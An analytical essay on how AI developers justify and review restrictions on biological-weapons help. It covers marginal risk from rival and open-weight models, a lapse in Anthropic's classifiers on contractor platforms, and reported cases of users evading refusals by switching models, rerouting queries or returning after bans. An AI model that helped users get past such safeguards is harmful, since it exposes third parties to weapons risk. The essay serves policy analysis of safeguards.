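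Neither point gives a precise limit, so the kind of restriction also matters. A restriction based on uncertain evidence is easier to defend if it is provisional, proportionate and open to review. Anthropic accepts much of this. In 2025 it declined to interpret its policy as requiring "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose drawbacks were out of proportion to their benefits. In February 2026 it doubted that extending its classifiers to novel weapons could reduce the risk to a very low level and still justify the harm to beneficial research. In June, with a more capable model, it imposed the broad block anyway, but narrowed it two months later.

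The safeguards on Opus 4 are a less encouraging example. Anthropic had described them as provisional, but by February 2026 it required ASL-3 for every model about as capable as Opus 4 or more so. It reserved its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2, and it still had "significant uncertainty" about the level of risk that Opus 4 posed. This is sensible, because a newer and better model is unlikely to be safer than one Anthropic couldn't clear. But safeguards aren't really provisional if nobody is collecting the evidence that could justify removing them.

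Such a restriction would be provisional only if the developer set a date for reviewing it, stated what result would lead it to relax the safeguards, and arranged for someone to look for that result. For a biological threshold, the result might come from a laboratory trial large enough to rule out the amount of uplift the developer considers dangerous. Companies that take in billions of dollars every quarter could afford even a trial several times larger than Active Site's.

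## Do restrictions prevent the harm they are meant to prevent?

A restriction on a model can fail to protect anyone, even if the model is as dangerous as its developer fears. Someone who wants a weapon may use another company's model or find a way past the safeguard. If nobody is seeking one, the restriction has nothing to prevent. A virology student whose question is blocked loses her answer whether or not the restriction prevents any harm. Since the developer refuses her for other people's sake, it needs some reason to think the refusal makes them safer.

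The decision rule in the last section used e for the share of the added risk that a safeguard removes. One way to break e down is

e = 1 − [s × u + (1 − s) × g]

where s is the share of would-be attackers who switch to another model, u is the help they get there as a fraction of what the restricted model would have given, and g is the share of the remaining attackers who get past the safeguard. Suppose half of them switch to a model that is 60% as useful, and a fifth of the others get through. Then e is 0.6, and with the rule's starting values the safeguard averts 120 expected deaths a year. If 90% switch to a model that is just as useful, e falls to 0.08 and the safeguard averts 16. All these figures are invented, but they show how much depends on what else the attacker can use.

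### Marginal and absolute risk

A model's marginal risk can be far smaller than its absolute risk, which is the danger it poses by itself with its safeguards in place. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and the yearly chance that someone uses one of them in an attack is one in a thousand. If one company blocks dangerous requests, the attacker uses one of the other two models and the chance hardly changes. If all three block them, the chance might fall almost to zero, even though each company can truthfully say that its own safeguards alone would make hardly any difference.

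Google accepts in its framework that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. That promise matters because a company that reported only its marginal risk could lead the public to underestimate a danger that several companies were creating together.

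### What developers may do when rivals are lax

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It may do so only if

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
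- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support this.

If the rival has no safeguards, even a weak filter would satisfy the last condition. Most of the protection then has to come from the first condition, which is also easy to meet, because OpenAI's own safeguards reduce the total risk less when the rival's are weaker.

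OpenAI also considers its rivals in ordinary release decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it weighs the risk that other developers' models already pose, among other factors. OpenAI does not apply the three conditions to that step, so a rival's lax standards could presumably influence a release without any public announcement.

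Google considers what other public models can do as one of several factors in deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It also considers how effective its safeguards are, how widely it is releasing the model, and how often similar harms have happened before. It adds that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It does not promise in that passage to announce such a judgement or to stay ahead of a rival.

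If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high, and defends going ahead partly by arguing that it would add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The report may also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

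Anthropic's other commitments about competitors mostly call for more caution. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. But both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design a new pathogen but could not replace Anthropic's researchers would trigger neither. A third commitment does cover biological risks. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it does not promise to delay anything.

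In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the collective action problem it fears had not yet arisen. OpenAI may change its clause in the rewrite it announced in August.

### If another model will answer, why refuse?

Open-weight models, which anyone may download, are the hardest substitutes to deal with. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and whoever runs them can remove the safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model can still add a classifier after release. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the leading closed models by some months in general ability. Their lag in biology is less certain, because a model can be close behind in programming and much further behind in virology.

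Rival models may also catch up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a covert distillation campaign by Alibaba, and accuses several other Chinese companies of doing the same. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little biology. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this, and it has not shown how capable any particular copy is in biology. But if the finding is right, a developer can't keep biological ability out of rival models just by making its own model refuse biology questions.

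A critic can therefore argue that refusing is pointless, because anyone with a serious plan to cause harm will download a model that answers. On this view, the restriction affects only the student, who just wants to know why her measurements disagree.

One of Anthropic's five biological cases gives the critic some support. A request for help with a grant application on a mosquito-borne virus came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Claude's classifier blocked the request. The platform's developer then routed refused biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and the virus research continued.

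In another case, by contrast, restrictions seem to have limited the help a user got. A scientist outside the United States used Claude to plan bird flu research over several weeks and thousands of messages. Classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked this work, so the scientist used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that their help was limited and mostly clerical. The company is assessing its own safeguards, and it can't see what the scientist did elsewhere. Still, the scientist would have had little reason to spend weeks with Haiku 4.5 if they'd had an unrestricted alternative as good as the blocked models.

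That case illustrates two replies to the critic. First, the substitutes may be worse, which would put u below 1 even for people who switch. Second, some people will not bother to switch, because running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware or a hosting service. The second reply supports the thresholds about novices better than those about expert teams, since a team with millions of dollars can easily rent a few computers.

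Restrictions can also help by delaying the spread of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before powerful hacking abilities spread. The idea works less well in biology, because a company can sometimes repair a browser within days, but developing and stockpiling vaccines usually takes much longer. A safeguard that averted 100 expected deaths a year would avert only about 50 in total if an equally useful open-weight model appeared after six months. But the developer can restrict its next model too, so the abilities available to everyone could stay several months behind the frontier for as long as open-weight models do.

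Finally, a developer that restricts its model may persuade others to do the same. Anthropic's commitment to match better safeguards at least gives competitors a way to influence it. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also urged governments and competitors to look for similar abuse when it published its misuse cases. The chance of persuading others is a good reason to restrict a model first, but that reason gets weaker if years pass and nobody follows.

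The critic's argument works best as a reason to retire old restrictions. Once a freely available model can explain something equally well, refusing to explain it protects almost nobody. But this doesn't show that a developer should release an ability that no open-weight model has yet. A developer could therefore regularly test the best open-weight models on the topics it blocks, and unblock the topics on which those models have caught up.

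### Eleven months without the classifiers

A restriction can also fail because the safeguard isn't running. Anthropic uses contractors, hired and vetted by outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. In August 2026 it disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on the contractors' platforms from May 2025, when it first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers in CB-1. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the records, so reviewing the flagged conversations later required going back to the transcripts.

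Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a few that were potentially dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse.

The review is least reassuring about red-teaming. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Red-teamers are hired to ask dangerous questions, so the attacker's would have looked like everyone else's. If 12 of the 378 conversations had been the attacker's, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 12 more than a third of the time, and staff who did read one might not have recognised it as an attacker's.

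But a clean result is unsurprising even if the danger is real. If one user in 100,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier base-rate example, there is about a 61% chance that a group of 50,000 contains no dangerous person. Outsiders also presumably did not know about the unfiltered access, so they had no reason to seek these jobs for it. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether the classifiers are necessary.

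Discovering the gap did change Anthropic's estimate of the risk. In its February 2026 report, while the gap was still open, the company rated the risk very low without considering the contractors' platforms. It now says the risk in February was low, which is one step higher. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis for security specialists, points out that this correction concerns known weapons. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

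That last inference matters for any estimate of e, because a developer can attack its own classifier thousands of times to measure how often it fails, but those tests don't cover conversations that never reach the classifier. The contractors' platforms had a second problem in the same period. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic found that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

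### Getting past a working safeguard

Some people also get past safeguards that are running as intended. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that its protections will hold against attackers who keep adapting. In its June 2026 system card, it called its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

An imperfect safeguard can still be useful if the developer catches people while they are trying to get past it. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of getting the attacker banned, and he keeps trying until one or the other happens. He has a 25% chance of succeeding before he is banned. Without monitoring, he could keep trying until he succeeded. In OpenAI's framework, monitoring is similarly meant to catch malicious users when the model fails to refuse. But a ban protects people only if it lasts, and the operator of the life-science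 platform had new accounts within days.

Anthropic's investigation of a weapons group in Yemen shows the value and limits of restrictions. The group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests, but not all, and eventually banned its accounts. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

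### How often does anyone try?

Estimating how much harm a restriction prevents requires some idea of how many people would otherwise cause it. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

The scientists in the five biological cases already had expertise, and several worked on projects with state support, so the cases don't show that novices like the attacker in CB-1 are trying to make weapons. Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of meaning harm. One of a group of users who reached Claude through a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for work on relatives of the smallpox virus. The classifier allowed it because the work was dual-use and explicitly aimed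 at weakening the virus. Such cases show that scientists doing sensitive research want the best models enough to evade restrictions, which suggests that they don't consider the alternatives equally good.

In the cyber cases in the same report, by contrast, people used Claude to attack real victims. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, and criminals who stole over a terabyte of data from a technology company. A developer that restricts help with hacking can therefore point to harm that is already happening, while one that restricts biology relies mostly on a forecast.

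### What can an absence of known attempts prove?

The absence of a confirmed attempt to build a biological weapon with Claude is some evidence that such attempts are uncommon, but its strength depends on what share of attempts Anthropic would detect. If Anthropic would detect half, and people made more than about six attempts in eight months on average, the chance of detecting none would be below 5%. If it would detect only one in ten, the average would have to exceed about 30 for the chance to be that low. The absence of a confirmed attempt is therefore a reason to lower an estimate of dozens of easily detected attempts, but it barely changes an estimate of one or two.

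The argument for restriction usually concerns harms that are much rarer still. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is one in a thousand each year, the chance of a decade without one is 99%. If the annual chance is one in a million, it is 99.999%. A decade without an attack is therefore barely any help in distinguishing the two risks, although one is a thousand times the other. For this reason, Google's practice of considering how often similar harms have happened before makes much more sense for fraud than for pandemics.

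An absence of attacks could also mean that the safeguards are working. To distinguish this from an absence of attackers, researchers would need to compare people who face the safeguards with similar people who don't. Users of downloaded models could be the second group, but nobody can monitor most of what they do. The absence of attacks therefore doesn't prove a developer's claim that its classifier has prevented them, or a critic's claim that there was nothing to prevent.

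### May a developer relax because others have?

Suppose a developer refuses to answer the student because thousands of people could die, and a year later answers her because a rival has started answering everyone. Those people are in at least as much danger as before, but refusing her no longer makes them safer. The developer's real reason for the restriction was therefore that it made the world safer than it would have been otherwise.

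This is consistent with a concern for third parties. Preventing harm to others justifies a restriction only to the extent that the restriction prevents such harm. If it prevents none, the student loses her answer and no one is protected. A developer that reasons this way should lift a useless restriction even if no rival is taking its customers. It should also be willing to tighten its safeguards when rivals tighten theirs, since its own model may then be the attacker's last option. Anthropic's commitments allow for such tightening, while OpenAI's clause on marginal risk covers only relaxing safeguards.

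The other reason for refusing is that a company should not help someone commit a crime, and this reason applies even when other models would help. A pharmacist who knows that a customer plans to poison his wife can't justify selling him the poison by saying that the shop next door would. Likewise, a developer should refuse a user who plainly wants a weapon. Answering the student's question, however, does not involve the developer in anyone's crime. A developer can therefore relax its rules for ambiguous scientific questions when good substitutes exist and still refuse obvious requests for weapons.

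A marginal argument also has to avoid circular reasoning. In the example of the three companies, each could cite the other two as its reason for having no safeguards, even though the three could end the danger together. Anthropic partly guards against this by defining a marginal argument in terms of the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. Published weights meet that description because the danger remains whatever anyone does next. A rival's closed model that lacks a classifier usually doesn't, because the rival could add one, and competitors or governments might persuade it to. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival also helps. It may prevent little harm at first, but it stops two companies from repeatedly using each other's cuts in safeguards to justify their own.
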